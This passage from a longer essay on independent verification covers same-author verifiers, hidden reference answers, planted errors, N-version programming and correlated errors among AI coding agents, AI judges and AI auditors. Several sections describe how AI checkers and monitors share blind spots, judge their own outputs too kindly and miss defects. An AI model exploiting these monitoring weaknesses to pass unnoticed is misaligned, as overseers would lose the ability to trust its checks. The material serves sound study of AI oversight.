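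*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a format for recording what an AI system decided and what happened next. The project has verifiers in Python and Node, but Abak does not present their agreement as independent evidence, because the same maintainer is responsible for both. An outside implementer, Joel Hillier of the company Certisyn, wrote another verifier and compared its results with the project's reference answers, finding that 17 agreed and one did not.

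The disagreement concerned a record signed with a key that had since been revoked. The reference answer listed the signature check as passing. Hillier's verifier stopped when it found that the key was revoked, so it reported the signature as not evaluated. The project's ledger records the mismatch as an error in the reference answer, not a fault in the rules verifiers must follow.

The package Hillier received included the expected answers. This makes the 17 agreements weaker evidence, since someone who can see the answers may adjust a program until it matches them, perhaps without meaning to. It doesn't weaken the disagreement, because Hillier reported it despite being able to see the expected answer. One implementer and 18 results are too few to show how often an outsider would find such an error.

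Another outsider, Emek Can Doğru, had written a program that produced records in an older version of the format. That version's specification allowed more than one reasonable reading of which bytes to sign, and Abak's verifiers rejected signatures made under the other readings. Abak had already removed the ambiguity from the newer version, but Doğru's work confirmed that a competent reader could run into it.

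If several outside programs agree with each other but differ from the reference, the reference is suspect. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on rebuilding old software with AI coding agents, recommends investigating whenever this happens. In one case, programs written by three AI models produced byte-identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference answers. The reference turned out to contradict a worked example in the specification. That example is better evidence than the agreement between the models, because three models can misread a text in the same way.

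Sometimes the reference is a whole program. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, audited the payment code of a working restaurant till. Claude models had written the code. Most of the audit ran against an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's servers, and the emulator came from the same author and the same family of models.

When a till sends the same payment request twice, the payment company returns an error that identifies the existing payment. The code looked for the identifier in one field of that error, and the emulator always put it there. One experiment on the payment company's test server showed that the real error carries it somewhere else, so the code's procedure for recovering from duplicate requests could never run against that server. More tests on the emulator would not have revealed this, because the emulator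 was built on the same misunderstanding. Dubray notes that the test server is not the live service and that the error's format may differ between versions.

In an AI audit, the list of harmful requests can have the same role as the emulator. If the staff who trained the model to refuse also wrote the 10,000 requests, they may have used the phrasings they trained it on. The rate of harmful answers would then be low in the audit but might be higher with real users, who may phrase their requests differently.

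### What same-author verifiers are good for

Dubray's audit also supports keeping such checks. The auditing models came from the same family as the ones that wrote the code, but they found seven gaps in how it handled failures before the experiment on the payment company's server. In two test runs, the till recorded a charge of $16.80 against an order for $21.80 and marked the order as paid, which is recognizably wrong without a fresh reading of the specification. The experiment later showed that one of the seven gaps could not occur in the way the audit had predicted, but the audit had taken only about a day.

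Authors also know where their programs are fragile. *5.1.1 Independent Testing*, a page from a syllabus for software testers, says that a tester's independence helps because the author and the tester have different biases, but that it does not replace familiarity, and that developers can efficiently find many defects in their own code. For catching arithmetic slips, altered files and crashes, a verifier by the same author is much better than none, and it may be all that a small project can manage.

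Publishing the verifier lets outsiders rerun the check and look for faults in the verifier itself. D'Erme could find the faults in Hill's verifier because the code and specification were public. If a developer publishes only the sentence "we verified this independently", outsiders have nothing to run or examine.

Outsiders make mistakes too. Hill answered four of D'Erme's strongest findings by pointing to the specification, which had already settled those cases. D'Erme accepted this and praised the documentation. During the review, one of Hill's checks caught garbled characters in D'Erme's output.

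However, one of those four answers did not hold up. D'Erme had questioned the rule that an unknown severity label counts as zero, and the specification did include that rule. Hill later built one of the four forgeries on this rule and then removed it. In the earlier notation, the specification could show that the program did what it was meant to do (P ⊨ S), but D'Erme was questioning whether the rule served the people relying on the result. A developer who tells an auditor that "the specification allows this" has answered only whether the program follows the specification.

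Sion and April measured the errors of fresh verifiers, AI agents that had not seen the builder's conversation. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests required behavior that the correct program did not have, mostly on points that the specification left open. The researchers had first classed 323 tests as wrong, but 282 of those were due to a defect in their own test runner, which could not run tests written in one common style and counted them as failures. The defect was found when a builder agent objected to the complaints it was receiving.

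In the first measurement, the most thorough verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Correcting the runner's defect reduced that to 8. A verifier's rejection is therefore a reason to investigate. The developer should have a chance to dispute it, and someone other than the developer should decide who is right.

### A second author, hidden answers and planted errors

The most direct fix is to have a second author write the verifier, working from the specification and the log format without seeing the counting program, its tests or the published 0.3%. Before writing any code, they should list everything the specification leaves unclear. If the log format includes the label "partial help" and the specification doesn't mention it, the second author has to ask about it. Whoever relies on the figure should answer, and the answer should go into the specification, where others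 can object to it. Separate authors still make some of the same mistakes, but with two of them there are two chances to notice a gap in the specification.

Sion and April tested a version of this with 46 planted faults in three small services. The verifier first wrote tests from the specification and could not change them afterwards. It then read the code and added more. Its tests caught 95.4% of the faults on average, and the builder's tests caught 85.1%. Most faults were easy for both. The verifier did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34. Their results did not differ on one of the three services. Builder and verifier were the same AI model in separate conversations, so the gain came from a fresh start with the specification, not from a different author in the ordinary sense.

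The verifiers' questions may be more useful than the extra faults they found. Verifiers that began with the specification raised at least one open point in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the document and payment service. The verifiers raised two of these in most runs, including whether an empty retry key is valid, and the builder never raised either. But no verifier asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, so one reader's questions can't be relied on to find every gap in the specification.

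The second repair is to hide the reference answers from the second author until that author has handed in a finished program and its outputs. For the company, a good reference set would be a few hundred logged answers, labelled by hand by people who used the written definition of "harmful" and had not seen the scorer's labels. This set would test the scorer as well as the programs. When a mismatch appears, the reviewer should consider whether the system, the verifier or the reference answer is at fault. The developer should then see the failing case but not the rest of the hidden set, because a developer who sees the whole set can adjust the system until it passes. Sion and April apply the same rule to their builder agents.

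Planted errors, like the altered answers in Frost's ML-KEM tests, show whether the verifier can reject anything. Someone changes a copy of the log or the published result in a known way, such as by removing 15 "harmful" lines, blanking some labels or replacing 0.3% with 0.1%, and records whether the verifier rejects it. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that errors written by a check's own author test only the author's consistency. After repairing their checks until none accepted any of 209 planted errors, they froze the checks and tried a new family of errors, and the checks accepted 23.3% of them. A report that a verifier caught every planted error should therefore state who chose the errors and whether anyone had already adjusted the verifier to catch them.

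Checks that pass when they find nothing need a further safeguard. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software that surrounds AI coding agents, tests whether that software stops an agent from reading files outside its workspace. The test passes if the outside file's contents never appear, which would also happen if the reading tool could not open any file. The benchmark therefore pairs such tests with a positive control, which confirms in the same set-up that a pass could be informative. If the control fails, the test counts as failed too. The company could do the same by adding one answer labelled "harmful" to a copy of the log and confirming that the verifier's count rises from 30 to 31.

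An outsider can use the same technique to expose a difference in interpretation. Suppose someone who regards partial help as harmful adds ten partially helpful answers to a copy of the log, labels them as the scorer would, and expects the count to rise from 30 to 40. Both of the engineer's programs will still report 30, and the engineer will have to explain why.

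## Judging how much a second language or a second team adds

A second programming language or a second team makes a check more expensive, so whoever pays will want to know how much it adds. Most of the evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s for making software more reliable. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and a voter selects the majority output. Engineers already used a similar method for hardware, where two working copies of a part can outvote a broken one.

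The technique depends on the assumption that programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input does not change the chance that another fails on it. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, two programs then fail together on one input in a million, and a vote among three goes wrong on about three in a million. Early supporters took care to keep the teams apart, and mostly assumed that independent failures would follow.

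### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption in 1986. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

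The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. To work out how many, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is P₀, and the probability that exactly one fails is P₁:

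P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently at the measured rates, there would be about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

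A shared classroom does not explain the common faults either, since they turned up in programs from both universities. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other students allowed for only one of these. One program failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

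Knight and Leveson thought the faults arose because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

### The dispute

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the specification was only six pages long and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis called the work a "casual programming process". The critics pointed to their own study, in which six teams each used a different language and the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

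In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. On the six-language study, they replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. On more testing, they cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the joint failures. People who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

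This account comes from one side of the dispute, but a NASA-led team later tested independence on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on that team. Knight and Leveson also claimed less than is often assumed. They concluded that failures were not independent for this one problem, and said that N-version programming might still be useful.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

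Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had by then shown mathematically why this should happen. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from a specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. A high θ means a hard input. The result takes four steps:

1. Pick one program and one input at random. The program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.
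2. Now fix the input x and pick two programs separately. Each fails with probability θ(x), and since nothing connects their authors, both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Average over all inputs. Two programs fail together on a random input with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

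The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic task, separately written programs fail together more often than independence implies.

Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.3. Then:

E[θ] = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00399

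(E[θ])² ≈ 0.000016

E[θ²] = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.000901

If the two programs failed independently, we would expect 16 joint failures over a million inputs. The correct figure is 901, about 57 times as many, and almost all of them fall on the hard 1% of inputs. If the first program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the chance that the second fails too rises from 0.4% to about 23%.

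Step 2 already assumes perfect isolation between the authors, so stricter rules about contact cannot remove the extra joint failures. Isolation still helps, because authors who talk can pick up mistakes from each other that they would not have made alone.

An auditor should not multiply the error rates of a program and its verifier to estimate how often both are wrong, because that assumes their errors are independent. If each mislabels 1% of answers, they could both mislabel the same answer anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time, so the overlap has to be measured. That may be impossible where the tolerable failure rate is extremely low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for such software.

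Adding more programs also helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails with probability 0.0002. A vote among five programs lowers that probability about a hundredfold, but would lower it more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, when five independent ones would be enough. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer on that input more likely.

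### Using a different method

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one team and easy for the other. With θ_A and θ_B for the two methods, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

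The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

In the numerical example, suppose method B also finds 1% of inputs hard, but a different 1% from method A. Each program is exactly as reliable as before, but the expected number of joint failures in a million inputs drops from 901 to about 7, which is less than the 16 expected if failures were independent. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the expected number is about 454.

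The lower figure is not safe to count on. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review this work and see no way at present to justify a negative covariance in a real project, because estimating θ would take a large number of separately written programs. They also warn that a different second method can still be a poor choice if its programs are so unreliable that they often fail on the first method's hard inputs too. When three programs vote, using different methods can even do worse than using one method for all three.

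The result still helps in choosing a verifier. A second language changes the notation, but the engineer in the invented example would probably loop through the log and match labels in either language. A different method would be to draw a few hundred answers at random, have people read them, and estimate the rate from that sample. This method has few hard cases in common with the counting program. An unfamiliar label in the log is hard for the program but not for people who ignore the labels, though they would struggle with technical answers that only a chemist could judge. A few hundred answers also give only a rough estimate of a rate near 0.3%.

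### Repeating the experiment with AI coding agents

AI coding agents have made extra programs cheap to develop, which removes one of the main objections to N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. They used the original specification word for word and had 23 AI models, run through five coding tools, each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

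Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. The other 21 failed together far more often than chance allows, with 429 joint failures against an expected 115. Changing the language did little to prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs (55%) they failed on exactly the same inputs. For pairs in the same language, the published totals give 40 of 64 (63%). Changing the coding tool made a similar difference. The failing inputs were identical in 87 of 158 pairs built with different tools (55%) and 34 of 52 built with the same tool (65%). These totals are possible only if 16 of the 21 faulty programs shared a single set of failing inputs.

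One mistake in geometry caused most of this. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are very different when the triangle is flat. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all of them has a radius of 13. If the condition allows a radius of 6, the faulty programs wrongly reject the points.

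Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification, but their own fault analysis only partly supports this. They found that two conditions don't specify how to measure an angle, and the choice matters at limited precision. The circle conditions were clear enough, but the agents got the geometry wrong. Clearer wording might have helped, but a test with one flat triangle would have exposed the mistake in any language.

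### Language, model and prompt

A single specification cannot show how far such a result generalises. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve AI models wrote solutions in five languages from three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one to reason step by step, and one for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests.

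They then simulated votes among the remaining programs, and counted a vote as reliable if the majority passed every test for a problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single program and 0.91 for a vote among five. They divided the gain from voting by the gain they calculated for the same programs if their failures had been independent. The ratio was 0.44 for a vote among five and 0.43 for a vote among three, so shared failures removed more than half of the possible gain.

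The same measure separates the effects of language, model and prompt. The table shows the share of the possible gain achieved by voting among five programs.

| What varies | All five programs the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| AI model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model mattered most, changing the language mattered somewhat, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. The rows do not fully isolate each change, because programs that share a language may still come from different models. That probably explains why the "same language" figure is well above the "same model" one. A developer who asks one model for five programs in five languages should expect a figure below 0.44.

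The gain also depends on which models are combined. The pair whose failures overlapped least achieved 0.69 of the possible gain, while one pair of weak models did worse by voting than its members averaged alone. No combination beat the strongest single model, which had a reliability of 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different-looking failures often had one cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which arose because the programs relied on overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout.

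### Does redundancy still help?

Shared failures reduce the benefit of extra programs but do not remove it. According to Ron and colleagues, Les Hatton's 1997 article *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* argued that a system with several versions can be usefully more reliable even though the versions do not fail independently. The 1986 programs support this. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a vote among three failed on about 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were much worse than some single programs, so the better average does not guarantee that a particular group will be more reliable than a single program.

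Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. Mean failures fell from 387 per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a vote, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The drop in the mean somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387, and a single bad program is easy to outvote. Voting could not help when two of the three programs contained the circle mistake. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

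*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports an analysis by Lui Sha, who asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on one reliable program or on three that vote, and almost always favoured the one. His argument is a good one for somebody building a flight computer, but it is weaker for somebody commissioning a check, because they would have nothing to compare a single program with, however carefully it was made.

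### Voting and verification

A voter has to produce an answer from the outputs of several programs, so it fails whenever most of them are wrong. A verifier only has to reveal that something is wrong. If its answer differs from the system's, someone investigates, whichever of the two made the mistake, so an error escapes only when both give the same wrong answer.

Some real systems run two programs and respond when their outputs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

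Mark Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers. They were right to count it for a system that must keep running, but the objection is stronger for verification than it was in the original dispute, because a verifier detects an error whenever two answers differ. Joint failure rates are therefore an upper limit on how often a comparison misses errors. When the output is yes or no, as with a label of "harmful" or "not harmful", there is only one possible wrong answer, so a comparison misses every joint failure.

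The published counts from the AI version of the experiment give an estimate of how often comparing two programs would reveal a fault. Suppose the system is one of the 21 faulty programs and the verifier is any of the other 47. In about a quarter of these pairings, the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, and a comparison may well show no mismatch. In the other three quarters, at least one of the million inputs produces a mismatch. Requiring a verifier in a different language hardly changes this, since the fault could go undetected in about 24% of pairings across languages and 25% within one.

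That estimate assumes a million comparisons. Most of the faulty programs failed on 419 inputs in a million, and all of them had passed 200 random tests. Comparing such a program with a correct one would expose the fault about 8% of the time with 200 random inputs and about 98% of the time with 10,000. Anyone reporting that two programs agreed should therefore say how many inputs they compared and how they chose them. A few inputs picked for their difficulty, like the flat triangle, can be more useful than thousands of random ones.

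Agreement between programs is also a poor substitute for reference answers. Some early supporters of N-version programming proposed to save money by testing two programs against each other and treating every matching output as correct. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments did this and so could not have noticed an error that the programs shared.

### What each addition is worth

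A second language on its own adds a little. In the contest study it raised the share of the possible gain from 0.37 to 0.44, and in the repeated Knight–Leveson experiment it made almost no difference to what a comparison would catch. It does protect against faults specific to a language or its tools. One of the 1986 programs failed 607 times because a function could finish without setting its result and then return whatever was in memory. None of the Pascal compilers in the experiment checked for this, but compilers for some other languages would have rejected the program. Sokolov's three-language wallet study had little protection beyond this kind.

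There is no comparable figure for a second human team. The 1986 experiment had 27 programs by 27 different people, and no group of programs by the same person to compare them with. It does show that working far apart and having different levels of experience don't guarantee different mistakes. A student in California with more than ten years of professional programming experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student in Virginia who had none. The nearest measurement is the effect of changing the AI model, which raised the share from 0.24 to 0.44, but nobody knows whether two people differ more or less than two models do. AI models can also share mistakes when they review work instead of writing programs.

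These experiments probably understate what a second team can contribute to an AI audit, because they left little to interpret. Contest problems have precise statements and one correct answer, and the missile specification had already been through a round of corrections. Nogueira and colleagues argue that if failures overlap on clean problems, they will overlap at least as much in messier software. That is plausible for coding mistakes, but less so for misreadings of a loose specification such as the company's.

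Suppose 60% of programmers would read "harmful" as excluding answers labelled "partly harmful", but the people relying on the figure want those answers included. If the same engineer writes both programs, in two languages, the programs will agree every time. With two separate authors, both take the narrow reading with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and they disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so nearly half the time somebody has to ask what "harmful" means. A majority vote among three authors would settle on the narrow reading with probability 0.65, and reporting only the winning figure would hide any disagreement.

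Someone who can make only one addition should therefore add a second author and let that author choose the language. Knight and Leveson describe a project that went further by having two specifications written independently in a formal language and checking them against each other for consistency before programming began. In another experiment, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, and Knight and Leveson considered their independence "syntactic only".

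## Using an AI model as the checker

A company that can't spare a second engineer can ask an AI model to write the verifier, or to review the work and report errors. Separate code is weak evidence that either kind of check is independent. One model can write two programs that share no code but contain the same mistake. A reviewing model always meets the requirement for separate code, because it contains none of the code it reviews, but it may have learned from the same data as the model that wrote the code and miss the same errors.

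A developer who asks one model for several programs and checks whether they differ can miss an unclear specification, because the programs may all follow the same wrong reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often write programs that agree in this way. This happened on 3% of the tasks in HumanEval, over 10% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench, three sets of coding problems that researchers generally assume to be clear. When Richter and Papadakis deliberately made the descriptions vaguer, the rate rose more than fivefold.

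### How much a second checker adds

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the overlap with a model from reliability engineering. Suppose that a system and its checker each miss a certain kind of fault with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each then has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance between them is ρp(1 − p). The covariance also equals the probability that both miss minus p², which gives

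P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The second term does the same work as the variance of difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

A similar argument covers a panel of n checkers. If they err independently, the average of their errors has variance p(1 − p)/n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the panel gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent checkers:

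effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many checkers join the panel, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes. Setting 2 = 9/(1 + 8ρ) gives a correlation of ρ = 3.5/8, or about 0.44. If a system and its checker have this correlation and each miss 10% of faults, both miss 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or about 4.9%, of all faults, compared with 1% if they were independent. The checker therefore misses about half of the faults that the system misses.

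### The panel of nine judges

The panel comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

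The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a slightly higher correlation, 0.44, because they calculated it from the rounded figure of two votes. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge was right more often than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same error rates. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

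Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and a judge that picks a defensible minority answer is marked wrong. Several models could therefore give the same "wrong" answers without sharing a weakness. But on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8, so people share errors too, but fewer. The study used classification tasks, and Kohli warns that the correlation between errors may differ in code review.

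### Whether a larger panel reaches a floor

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that more reviewers from the same family eventually stop helping. In their model, a fault defeats every model in the family with probability γ, for instance because the training data of all of them contained the same error. Otherwise each model misses the fault independently with probability q. The probability that k reviewers all miss it is

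γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving γ. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.4375, γ is about 4.6%, and adding reviewers cannot bring the figure below that. A single reviewer whose misses were independent of the system's would bring the figure down to 1%.

The floor follows from the assumption that some faults are invisible to the whole family. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, pointed out that a different assumption fits the same two numbers. Suppose instead that faults vary in difficulty, as inputs do for Eckhardt and Lee, and reviewers miss hard ones often but not always. Ghanem and Al-Bander give these figures for the two models:

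| Number of reviewers | All miss, with a shared blind spot | All miss, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |
| No limit | 4.6% | 0% |

Measurements on pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish between the two columns, so the true floor could be as high as 4.6% or as low as zero. Telling the columns apart requires testing at least three reviewers on known faults.

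In a rough comparison, Kohli's counts fit the varying-difficulty model better than the shared-blind-spot model. Given the panel's average error rate of 32.5% and its correlation of 0.391, the shared-blind-spot model predicts that all nine judges would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 pairs and all nine right on about 116. The varying-difficulty model predicts 47 and 288, close to the actual counts of 51 and 290. This panel therefore shows little sign of a high floor. However, its judges came from seven families, and there might well be more faults that nine versions of one model would all miss.

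### Newer models and other vendors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choice with a reference label. These are the results on 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench:

| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
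|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strong models from three companies were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not visibly reduce the correlation.

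Part of this correlation may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly counts as mistaken, so accurate judges appear to err together. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 5% of the pairs. The measured correlation would be about 0.33, even though the judges' real mistakes are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could distort their estimates. They checked the effect of random label errors, but they did so on the open-weight judges, whose many real mistakes would hide that effect.

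The mixed panel had the highest effective number because the errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. But its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strong models. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so adding a poor judge can raise it if that judge makes different mistakes from the others. A weak model used as a second checker will probably raise many false alarms.

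Other studies disagree about how much changing vendors helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt that were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the most similar. Buyers have to measure the overlap on the task in question because they can't infer it from the vendors' names.

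### Favouring one's own answers

A model can also judge work too kindly because the work is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Because a strong model may deserve a high score for its own work, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested for self-preference by comparing each judge with the others. Eight models ranked eight sets of answers in a medical evaluation. Each model, including those with the weakest answers, placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average.

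The bias can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that every judge it tested favoured its own output. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen models, the judge also favoured the other model's output.

These studies measure how judges rank answers by quality, and a judge that ranks its own answer too high might still notice that the answer is dangerous. To find out whether its scorer overlooks harm in answers from related models, the company could have people label answers from several chat models, including one from the scorer's own family, and compare how often the scorer misses harmful answers from each.

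### What an AI auditor caught

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured a complete system of this kind, called CrossAudit. The auditing model must come from a different vendor from the model that did the work, and ordinary code checks whatever code can check.

In the first experiment, a small Claude model wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. The model could see some of each problem's tests, and the rest were hidden. Dong called a program defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. This gave 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones, and Dong drew 150 of the correct ones for comparison. The auditor, GPT-5.6-terra, read each program with its specification and visible tests eight separate times. A program counted as flagged if the auditor reported a fault serious enough to block it in any of those readings.

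One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings flagged 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added nearly two percentage points, so more readings would probably have caught more defective programs. Pooling 20 readings from three models flagged 48.2% of the defective programs, but also 36.0% of the correct ones.

At these rates, a clean report only slightly lowers the chance that a program is defective. Before the audit, 110 of the 1,020 programs (10.8%) were defective. If the auditor read each program eight times, it would clear about 841, of which 77 (9.2%) would be defective. It would flag about 179, of which 33 would be defective. But the 110 defective programs had already passed the visible tests, so the auditor might catch a larger share of ordinary coding mistakes.

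The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. Dong added one sentence that told the auditor to find what the visible tests do not cover. The share of defective programs caught in eight readings rose to 60.9%, and the share of correct programs flagged rose to 36.7%. In a separate experiment on scientific code, the instructions first described a whole research problem, although each program was meant to solve only one step. The auditor flagged 87.7% of defective programs and 68.7% of correct ones, sometimes because the program did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step, these figures fell to 72.8% and 36.0%. Because the instructions changed both rates, an AI auditor's catch rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and the exact instructions.

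### Why the vendor comparison is unclear

Dong also tried an auditor from the same vendor as the programmer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, compared with 33 for GPT-5.6-terra. At least three things besides the vendor differed, so this result does not establish that a model overlooks mistakes made by models from the same vendor.

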